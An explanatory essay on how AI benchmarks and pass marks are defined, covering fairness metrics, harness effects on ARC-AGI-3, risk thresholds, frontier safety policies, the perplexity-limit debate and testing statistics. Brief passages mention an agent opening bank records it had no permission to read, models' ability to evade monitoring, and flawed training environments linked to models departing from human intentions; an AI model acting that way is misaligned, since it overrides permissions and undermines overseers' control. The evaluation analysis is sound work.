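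Guldimann and colleagues averaged the scores because the Act does not rank its requirements. Mistral-7B scored 0.40 on technical robustness and safety but still reached 0.72 overall, helped by 0.99 on privacy and 0.98 on societal and environmental well-being. Averaging lets a strong score make up for a weak one, which is hard to reconcile with NIST's remark about the weakest characteristic. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes another index that weights its four dimensions equally. Equal weighting is a judgment that a point lost on safety is worth exactly a point gained elsewhere. The COMPL-AI researchers did not intend a ranking and said their results had no legal standing. A forum that wants a verdict would do better to set a minimum for each quality.

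According to the project's software page, *COMPL-AI*, from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, the team is now replacing tests that have become too easy or whose questions may have leaked into training data, and plans to cover the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The current list includes harder mathematics and programming tests but none for privacy. Some suites have kept their names but now work differently, for instance by scoring a model's full written answer instead of the probabilities it assigns to the options. The team therefore warns against directly comparing old and new scores. A contract that required "0.8 on COMPL-AI" without naming a version would now be ambiguous.

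### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly. They call such a quality a construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is meant to. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to test suites for language models. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, narrowed them down with keywords and AI screening, and had 29 experts review the remaining 445.

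Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Suites for alignment (how well a model's behavior matches human intentions) often measured contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the suites used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from readily available data, and another 27% took some. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered evidence that their suite was valid.

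Convenient data can subtly distort a test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that doesn't allow calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Similarly, a benefits company that tested its software only on typed, complete claims would not learn how well it handles handwritten ones.

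Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its creators meant it to measure multi-step reasoning and scored answers by exact match. But a model can reason soundly and still fail a problem because it misreads the text or makes an arithmetic error. It can also succeed because it saw the question in training, and models do significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for school mathematics, but that the broader claim that it measures "logical reasoning" needs more support.

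These percentages are rough, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out suites that AI companies had released without publishing at a conference, and it stopped at 2024. But the defects are so common that the broad finding probably doesn't depend on a few disputed ratings.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two statistical checks. If several suites all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). Scores on these suites should also correlate less with scores for other abilities than with one another (discriminant validity). The simplest statistical model behind these checks treats each score as the sum of a shared hidden ability, an effect specific to the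 suite, and measurement error. Agreement between suites is necessary but not enough, since suites that all reward long answers would also agree.

"Compliance with the EU AI Act" looks doubtful by this standard. The Aithos Research Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit, used a platform called LARA to test AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). SecurityBrief UK reports that the ten test scenarios came from the Act and EU privacy law and covered issues such as unlawful manipulation and misuse of personal data. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, complied in about 54% of cases and GPT-5.5 in about 38%. *Top AI Models Consistently Break EU Regulations, Study Finds* (Chandler, 2026) gives 7% for the lowest scorer, Kimi K2.6.

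The 2024 models had all scored above 0.7 on COMPL-AI. The two tests used different models and scales, so the gap does not measure decline. It more likely arises because the tests measure different things. COMPL-AI mostly tests how a model answers questions, while LARA tests whether an agent chooses an unlawful course of action. LARA is closer to what the office needs to know about a system that will act on claimants' files, although ten scenarios are not many.

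### One word, incompatible measures

Tests of fairness can disagree even if every one of them is accurate. For example, a tool might flag claims for a caseworker in two groups of claimants. In group A, 50% of claims contain a serious error, and in group B 20% do. In both groups, the tool catches 80% of the faulty claims, and its precision, the share of flagged claims that are faulty, is also 80%.

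Of 1,000 claims in group A, 500 are faulty and the tool catches 400. Those 400 are 80% of all its flags, so it raises 500 flags, of which 100 are wrong. The false positive rate, the share of valid claims wrongly flagged, is therefore 100 out of 500, or 20%. Of 1,000 claims in group B, 200 are faulty and the tool catches 160. It raises 200 flags, of which 40 are wrong, so the false positive rate is 40 out of 800, or 5%.

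The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general formula in 2017. Let *p* be the share of claims that are faulty, *t* the share of faulty claims that the tool catches, and *v* its precision. Out of *N* claims, the tool correctly flags *tpN*. For every correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones, and the wrong ones fall on the (1 − *p*)*N* valid claims. Dividing the wrong flags by the valid claims gives

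false positive rate = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If *t* and *v* are the same in both groups, only *p*/(1 − *p*) can differ. It is 1 in group A and 1/4 in group B, so valid claims in group A are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Better software can't remove this difference while *t* and *v* stay equal, unless precision reaches 100% and no valid claims are flagged. Otherwise the three measures can match only if the groups have the same share of faulty claims or the tool catches nothing.

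The office can make any two of the measures equal and let the third differ:

| Held equal | Precision (A / B) | Faulty claims caught (A / B) | Valid claims wrongly flagged (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and share caught | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 5% |
| Share caught and false positives | 94% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 5% / 5% |
| Precision and false positives | 80% / 80% | 20% / 80% | 5% / 5% |

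With the tool in the first row, the company could truthfully tell the office that a flag means the same thing in both groups, but a claimants' charity could also truthfully object that honest families in group A wait for their money four times as often as those in group B. Claimants will probably prefer the second row, but it requires the tool to be much more precise in group A. The third row is easy to achieve because the tool can ignore most of the faulty claims in group A, though few people would call that fair to group B.

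So a benchmark that requires "fairness" has to name the groups and the kind of error. It also has to state whether the error rates must be equal or only stay below a ceiling, and which other measures may differ as a result. The office's rule of at most 2 wrongly flagged claims in 100 is a ceiling on false positives. If the tool still caught 80% of faulty claims and reached that ceiling in both groups, its precision would be 98% in group A and 91% in group B. Caseworkers should expect that difference and not report it as a fault. This example supports Gursoy and Kakadiaris's view that the choice between such measures depends on values.

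The benchmark must also define how to establish which claims are faulty. The 50% in group A presumably comes from past decisions by caseworkers. If they checked that group more closely, some of the difference between the groups may reflect that extra scrutiny. The definition of accuracy that NIST uses allows for this difficulty by referring to true values "or the values accepted as being true".

Even a full statistical definition leaves out some unfairness. NIST notes that a system with balanced predictions can still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. A claimant who cannot use the online form never enters the data, so none of the three rates would include that person.

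### What a complete benchmark states

A benchmark is complete when two competent testers, working separately, would run essentially the same test. The benefits office might need the following entries, which are again invented, to meet that standard.

| Element | The office's entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Sort new housing-support claims into those ready for payment and those that need a caseworker |
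| Population | A random sample of last year's claims, including handwritten ones, with separate results for each group |
| Test set-up | The version and settings that the office will use, with access to the same records |
| Effort allowed | One attempt per claim, within the computing budget in the contract |
| Metric | The share of valid claims wrongly flagged and the share of faulty claims caught |
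| Scoring | Two caseworkers judge each claim without seeing the software's result, a third settles disagreements, and an unreadable output counts as a flag |

The metric has two parts because software that never flags anything would meet a limit on wrong flags. If the system acts as an agent, the office should also measure how it reaches its results. An accuracy score would count a correctly sorted claim as a success even if the agent had first read bank records that it had no permission to open. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking signals such as how often an agent violates its constraints and whether its records are complete.

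The number of attempts allowed can greatly change a result. If a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it will solve it at least once in ten tries about 97% of the time. The 97% figure is relevant to misuse, because someone trying to do harm with the model can keep trying. The office needs the 30% figure, because a claimant gets only one decision.

Test set-up is easy to overlook, but in 2026 it became the subject of a public dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a test suite that puts AI systems in unfamiliar interactive puzzles without giving them the rules or the goal. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software around a model, which determines what tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests. Changing the harness can change the score even when the model stays the same.

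In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported much better results when the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material. OpenAI argued that every test measures a model together with its set-up. ARC Prize, which runs the test, replied that using one standard set-up, with no special settings for any provider, keeps comparisons fair.

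ARC Prize later published results for both arrangements in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which cost $26,000, and 99.9% on one adapted to the provider, which cost $19,000. On the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it selects. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning so it can reuse earlier work, which may be why the better result also cost less.

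A benchmark that demanded "85% on ARC-AGI-3" without specifying the set-up would therefore pass or fail GPT-6 Astra depending on which set-up was used. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, scored 100%, but only with a special set-up of this kind.

Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores are correct, and they suit different decisions. An office comparing models from several companies has good reason to use a standard set-up, so that it doesn't mistake better surrounding software for a better model. Once it has chosen a product, it should test it with the settings it will use every day. If the company later changes how much the system remembers from one claim to the next, the old score no longer applies, even though the model is the same.

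## Choosing the pass mark

Once the office has a complete benchmark, it still has to decide which scores are good enough. Its limit of 2 wrongly flagged claims in 100 has so far been a placeholder. Wherever the office puts the pass mark, it will sometimes accept a company that should fail (a false acceptance) or turn away one that should pass (a false rejection). A stricter mark means fewer false acceptances and more false rejections.

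### A rule from the costs of error

Let *p* be the probability, given everything the office knows, that the company is a bad choice. Let *C*<sub>FA</sub> be the cost of a false acceptance and *C*<sub>FR</sub> the cost of a false rejection, each compared with making the right decision. If the office accepts the company, its expected cost is *p* × *C*<sub>FA</sub>. If it rejects the company, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FR</sub>. Accepting is cheaper when

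*p* × *C*<sub>FA</sub> < (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FR</sub>

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives

*p* < *C*<sub>FR</sub> / (*C*<sub>FA</sub> + *C*<sub>FR</sub>)

If accepting a bad company does as much harm as rejecting a good one, the office should accept any company that is less than 50% likely to be a bad choice. If a false acceptance does 9 times as much harm, the limit falls to 10%, and if it does 99 times as much, to 1%. Only the ratio matters, so the office has to decide how many good companies it would turn away to avoid accepting one bad one, but it doesn't have to put a monetary value on the harm to a family that misses rent.

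In the earlier example, a company that passed the easy test still had a 39% chance of being careless. By this rule, the office should accept that company only if a false acceptance is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a false rejection. If the company had passed the test that stopped most careless companies, the office could accept it even if a false acceptance were up to 9.5 times as bad.

To turn the limit into a pass mark, the office also needs to know how the risk varies with the score. Suppose past contracts showed the following pattern (the figures are invented).

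| Valid claims wrongly flagged in the test | Companies with this score that proved a bad choice |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% |
| 2 in 100 | 6% |
| 3 in 100 | 20% |
| 4 in 100 | 45% |

If a false acceptance is 9 times as bad as a false rejection, the pass mark should be 2 in 100. If it is 3 times as bad, the limit on *p* is 25% and the pass mark can be 3 in 100. If it is 99 times as bad, no pass mark on this test is strict enough, and the office would need better evidence or a way to make a bad choice less harmful, such as having caseworkers review every claim.

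The office should apply the limit to companies right at the pass mark. If equal numbers of companies had each score, those at 3 in 100 or better would prove a bad choice about 9% of the time on average. The better companies bring that average under a 10% limit, even though the weakest ones carry a 20% risk.

Hardly any forum has a table like this, so in practice *p* is a rough estimate. The rule is still useful because it separates disagreements about *p*, which call for more evidence, from disagreements about the cost ratio, which more evidence may never settle.

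### Who bears the costs

When the office wrongly rejects a good company, the company loses a sale and claimants stay with the old procedure, which may be slower. When it wrongly accepts a bad one, families wait for money they are entitled to and the office handles their complaints. The company loses money from that mistake only if a contract, a regulator or a court makes it pay.

Suppose a false acceptance costs $4 million in total, including $250,000 in penalties paid by the company, and a false rejection costs $1 million, all of it the company's lost profit. If everyone's costs count, the limit on *p* is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. If only the company's count, it is 1/(0.25 + 1), or 80%. A company that set its own pass mark could therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still sell a product that was probably a bad choice. A penalty of $4 million would lower its limit to 20%.

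Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give this gap between private and public costs as the main reason to define limits by harm to society. They add that companies have strong incentives to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate, which is harder if the limit is already set.

The public doesn't always want the stricter mark, though. A family that waits eleven weeks under the old procedure may fear a false rejection more than the company does.

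### Four bases for a pass mark

Few regulators work out a cost ratio. Koessler and colleagues reviewed practice in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries, and found that most regulators seem to have copied numbers from elsewhere. Shipping regulators were an exception and used systematic cost-benefit analysis. Other regulators looked at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving.

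The basis can decide the verdict. Suppose the benefits company's system wrongly flags 3 valid claims in 100.

| Basis | What the office compares the system with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | A ceiling of 2 in 100 | Fail |
| As low as reasonably practicable | The same system with an affordable extra check, at 2.2 in 100 | Fail until the company adds the check |
| No worse than what it replaces | Caseworkers, who wrongly hold up 4 in 100 | Pass |
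| Current best practice | A rival product, at 1 in 100 | Fail |

A pass mark can be an absolute limit on risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. With a limit like this, companies know in advance what they must achieve, and a regulator can hold very different hazards to the same standard.

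But it is often hard to explain why a pass mark is set where it is. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times stricter. The two limits cover different activities, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

It also matters whether the error limit applies to each claim or to each family over a year. If the office reassessed every family monthly and errors were independent, a limit of 2 in 100 per claim would allow the software to wrongly flag about 22% of eligible families at least once a year (1 − 0.98<sup>12</sup>). In practice, the software would probably flag the same families repeatedly, so the harm would fall more heavily on fewer families.

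The principle of reducing risk to **as low as reasonably practicable** (ALARP) goes back to a British workplace-safety law of 1974. Many industries combine it with two absolute limits. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable however much it would cost to reduce. Below it, the operator must keep reducing the risk until it falls below the lower limit or further reductions would cost a "grossly disproportionate" amount.

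The office might set the limits at 5 errors in 100 and 1 in 200. The company's system, at 3 in 100, would fall between them. If a quick second reading of flagged claims cut the error rate to 2.2 in 100, it would spare 400 of the 50,000 families with valid claims a delay each year. At a cost of $60,000, that is $150 per family. Even if the office valued the harm of a delay at only $100, the company would have to add the check, because $150 is not grossly more than $100, but it could refuse a measure that cost $10,000 per family. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not require the check, because it would cost more than the harm it prevented.

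Under ALARP, a company that has already met the ceiling is still under pressure to reduce risk. Critics call the rule vague, and with reason, since it is unclear whether $400 per family is grossly disproportionate. They also say that it encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. And the company can exaggerate what a safety measure would cost, because it usually knows more about the cost than the office does.

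**No worse than what it replaces.** The best argument for this basis is that a fixed ceiling can keep a worse system in place. Under the ceiling of 2 errors in 100, the office would reject software that makes 3 and keep caseworkers who make 4, so 500 more families a year would have to wait. US nuclear regulators reasoned similarly when they compared nuclear power with coal.

The comparison requires somebody to measure the caseworkers' error rate, which few offices will have done. It can also hide harm to a smaller group. Suppose caseworkers wrongly hold up 4 in 100 valid claims in every group. The software wrongly holds up 2 in 100 in a group that files three quarters of the valid claims, and 6 in 100 in the group that files the rest. Its overall rate is 3 in 100, so it passes, even though it wrongly holds up more of the smaller group's claims than the caseworkers did.

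Nobody has settled what the baseline is for frontier AI. Koessler and colleagues ask whether it should include AI systems already on the market, and whether a company may count its own. If companies could also count the systems they expect from competitors, each could justify being reckless by predicting that the others would be.

The office could set the pass mark at the performance of the best product on the market, as regulators in some fields do when they require the "best available technology". Nobody has to estimate the risk, and a company can hardly call a standard impossible if a rival already meets it. The standard also becomes stricter as products improve. But if only one supplier reaches 1 in 100, the office may end up with a monopolist. And if the best product wrongly flagged 6 in 100, any company that matched it would pass despite holding up 3,000 families a year.

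The office would do best to combine these bases. It could require the software to be no worse than caseworkers in any group, apply ALARP to the remaining errors, and reserve the absolute ceiling for a level of harm it would not tolerate from caseworkers either. Under those rules, a ceiling of 2 in 100 makes sense only if the office is prepared to retrain or replace its caseworkers too.

### The limits frontier developers set for themselves

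Frontier developers have a harder problem, because the harms they worry about most are rare or have never happened. Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit. A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a model must not add more than a stated number of percentage points to the probability that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. A *capability threshold* is an ability, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, that makes extra safety measures necessary.

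The same capability can carry very different risks. A model's knowledge of pathogens poses less risk if only 20 vetted researchers can use the model than if anyone can. The risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself. Risk thresholds account for all this, so Koessler and colleagues consider them better in principle. In practice, capabilities are much easier to test. There is little data on past incidents from which to estimate risk, and a company can choose assumptions that produce a low estimate.

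They therefore recommend using both. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace the paths by which a model might cause harm, and work out the capability level at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. Day-to-day decisions would mostly depend on the capability threshold. This is sensible, but a company can easily skip the first step. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. A capability threshold set with little attention to likelihood might correspond to almost any level of risk.

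*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) confirms that capability thresholds are the most common kind in developers' frameworks. It also recommends that risk thresholds be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same conclusion.

Anthropic's framework has moved away from that kind of specificity. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, in September 2023, and 11 others have followed. The first version matched levels of capability with required safeguards. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if it was "sufficiently far" from the capability thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the company had put the stricter safeguards in place. The rule wasn't numerical, but an outsider could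 at least ask which condition applied.

Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on July 8, has main sections on industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety work, risk reports and governance. The safety levels that once organised the policy now have their own heading only in an appendix. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the fundamental design principle of version 3.0 and says the change broke promises people had relied on. GovAI thinks that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow.

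A rule that a company will drop under pressure does little to protect the public, but a flexible policy gives a forum little to judge by. The parts of the new policy that are easier for outsiders to check are procedural, such as whether a risk report exists and who reviewed it. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, the power to request external reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. This strengthens the process but doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk.

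### The perplexity proposal

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit that several companies could share. On November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads text it did not see in training and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Its loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/5 would have a perplexity of 5.

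On November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen over time, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

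In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the education technologist Stephen Downes dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". He is right about the current text, since it sets no limit. But the monitoring condition is worthwhile because it ties the pass mark to the quality of the safeguards, which is a better basis for judging a developer than the size of its model.

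Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text. It does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks such as coding and receives feedback. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

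| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that a low loss shows a model has at least a certain level of capability, but a high loss does not show that the model lacks that capability. This is a serious objection to using loss as a pass mark, but a weaker one to using it as an alarm, because a model that crossed the limit would still deserve closer examination.

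Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the measure by changing their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they might have more trouble with an unusual way of dividing text into tokens, which a company could adopt for legitimate reasons.

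Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk that models depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Pachocki had already acknowledged several of these difficulties. Larsen and colleagues list four from the original post: scores are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to particular dangers, they don't capture progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. They add that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and could then advance very quickly once it was lifted. They would still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would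 slow development and companies could improve the standard later.

Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors embedded in the companies would verify the results. These measures relate more directly to the dangers that worry both companies, but Kaplan did not propose a pass mark for them either. Outsiders also cannot recalculate scores on an internal index.

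The reply also weakens the case for limits based on computing power. According to Faisal, most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. ARI's proposal uses that figure to decide which developers a law should cover, so a cutoff applied to each model separately would miss these models. Koessler and colleagues recommended compute thresholds only as a first filter, and even for that purpose the number now needs revising.

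### From several pass marks to one verdict

Kaplan's list has several measures, and so does any serious threshold. Someone has to decide how they combine.

The strictest rule is that a system must pass every test. The benefits office already has a rule like this, because its limit on wrong flags applies to each group of claimants. With seven groups, there are seven tests. If a sound system has a 95% chance of passing each one and the results are independent, its chance of passing all seven is 0.95<sup>7</sup>, or about 70%, so the office would reject about three sound systems in ten. To bring that down to one in twenty, each test would have to pass a sound system 99.3% of the time. The office would reject fewer sound systems if the same ones tended to fail several tests.

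One remedy is to allow a second attempt at any failed test, which raises the sound system's chance of passing everything to 98%. But it also helps a system with a serious fault in one group. If that system has only a 10% chance of passing the group's test, its chance of passing all seven rises from 7% to 19%. Whether that is a good exchange again depends on the cost ratio.

The office could instead average the scores. Suppose it scores the company from 0 to 1 on seven qualities and requires an average of 0.80. A company that scores 0.95 on six of them and 0.10 on the seventh, handling appeals, averages 0.83 and passes. Averaging helped Mistral-7B in the same way on COMPL-AI.

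No set of weights would catch a grave failure regardless of which of the seven qualities it occurred in. Giving appeals more weight would fix this case. If appeals have weight *w* and the other qualities share the rest, the total is 0.95 − 0.85*w*, which falls below 0.80 when *w* exceeds about 0.18. But every quality would need that much weight, and seven weights of 0.18 add up to more than 1. Averages suit measures that can make up for one another, such as three tests of the same skill. The office needs a separate minimum for anything that could do grave harm.

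It can also grant different levels of permission. The rule about error severity then gives each level its own limit (the severity ratios are invented).

| Permission | Cost of false acceptance relative to false rejection | Highest acceptable chance of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month trial, with caseworkers reviewing every claim | 3 times | 25% |
| One year, with caseworkers deciding flagged claims | 9 times | 10% |
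| Software rejects claims without a caseworker | 99 times | 1% |

With levels, the office doesn't have to choose between full approval and none, and a new company can build a record where mistakes do little harm. Koessler and colleagues describe similar arrangements in which exceeding a limit triggers a notice to the regulator or further tests. However, outsiders may not notice the limits on an approval. A company with permission for a trial can truthfully advertise that the office has approved its software, and another office may buy the software to reject claims automatically.

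### Who may choose the numbers

Choosing a pass mark requires an estimate of *p* and a ratio of costs. Testers and statisticians are the right people to estimate *p*, with data that companies may have to supply. But testers and statisticians have no special authority over the ratio, which represents how much a family's missed rent matters compared with a lost sale or a slower service. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, and mention public consultation as one way to include other people. If regulators don't choose, companies will make the same judgments implicitly every time they release a model.

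OpenAI agrees in principle. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), the company wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, and admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman again left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They suggested a measure and a condition for the first limit, but society still has no procedure for deciding.

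A regulator would have trouble choosing a good pass mark by itself. Koessler and colleagues note that developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might misuse them. So developers have to be involved, but they can explain the drawbacks of a stricter limit without having a vote on where it is set.

Elected bodies have their own bias. Most voters in the benefits office's district pay for housing support and don't receive it, so a council might care more about faulty claims than about families wrongly kept waiting. Consulting claimants would help, though the majority could still outvote them. Some regulators set stricter limits to protect vulnerable people, as US rules do for oil and gas facilities near schools, hospitals and prisons. The council could set stricter limits for families facing eviction, and publish the cost ratio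 it used so a court or a claimants' charity could challenge it.

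## How much testing shows that a pass mark has been met

Suppose the council keeps the limit of 2 wrongly flagged claims in 100, and the benefits company's software wrongly flags 3 of the 200 valid claims in its test. That is 1.5 in 100, which is within the limit, but it is only an estimate of how often the software will err on future claims. Software with a true rate of 3 in 100 would do at least this well in about 15% of such tests, because some samples contain few difficult claims.

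A benchmark therefore needs a confidence level as well as a value. "At most 2 errors in 100, with 95% confidence" means that a system exactly at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time. Three errors in 200 don't meet that standard, because they are compatible with a true error rate as high as 3.8 in 100.

The 95% is a property of the test, not the probability that a system that passed is within the limit. That probability also depends on what share of the systems companies submit are within it.

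### The number of trials

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and the failures are independent. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% confidence, a system at the limit must have at most a 5% chance of doing this, so (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

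*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

If the limit is one failure in 1,000 uses, *n* is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure. When *p* is small, *n* is close to 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Limit on failures | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 149 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
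| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

The formula also gives the highest failure rate a robot could still have after a run of trials without a failure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, calculates that this rate is 13.9% after 20 successes in 20 trials and 5.8% after 50 in 50.

The usual formula for error bars multiplies 1.96 by the square root of *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*, where *s* is the score and *n* is the number of test items, so a perfect score appears to have no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations of thousands of tests. With 100 items, intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The paper recommends Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones, which standard software can compute in a line or two of code.

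Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same arithmetic to eight test suites that developers cite as evidence of safety. The largest has 2,100 items, too few to show that harmful outputs occur less than once in 1,000 prompts. A model with exactly that rate would produce no harmful outputs on AdvBench, a widely used suite of 520 prompts, 59% of the time. But seven of the eight suites are large enough to show a rate below 1 in 100. Kaur therefore rejects the view that such suites are close to worthless, and asks developers to report what rate a result with no harmful outputs supports, which for AdvBench is below about 1 in 174.

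### What a strict test costs good systems

If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 uses, a system that fails once in 2,000 uses is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22% chance (0.9995<sup>2,995</sup>) of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. Even a system ten times as good as required would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

The remedy is to run more trials and allow some failures. For each number of permitted failures, the tester finds the smallest *n* at which a system exactly at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time.

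| Failures allowed | Trials | Passes if it fails 1 in 1,000 | Passes if it fails 1 in 2,000 | Passes if it fails 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 5% | 46% | 99% |
| 12 | about 19,400 | 5% | 82% | over 99% |

Protection against bad systems is the same in every row. The extra trials, about six and a half times as many in the last row, only make the test fairer to good ones. Companies that believe their systems are good therefore have a reason to pay for longer tests.

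The office faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Software that wrongly flags 1 valid claim in 100 has a 22% chance of making no errors in 149 valid claims, and an 82% chance of making no more than 12 in about 970. But the limit applies to each group of claimants separately, so the office needs about 970 valid claims from every group, and two caseworkers have to judge each one. Some groups may file only 400 valid claims a year. With that many, the office could allow 3 errors, and the same software would pass only 43% of the time. For such a group, the office can wait for more data, accept less confidence, or often reject good software. Merging the group with a larger one would defeat the purpose of separate limits.

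Some tests should therefore have a third result. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, returns "inconclusive" when the evidence supports neither a pass nor a fail. In one of its examples, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time, but after 50 runs the lower end of the confidence interval is 78.9%. The office could respond to an inconclusive result with a three-month trial, which would also produce more data.

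### Repeated attempts

A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test designed to give 95% confidence. If the company makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. The company could then show the office a genuine record of 2,995 trials without a failure, and the office could not tell from it that there had been 19 other attempts.

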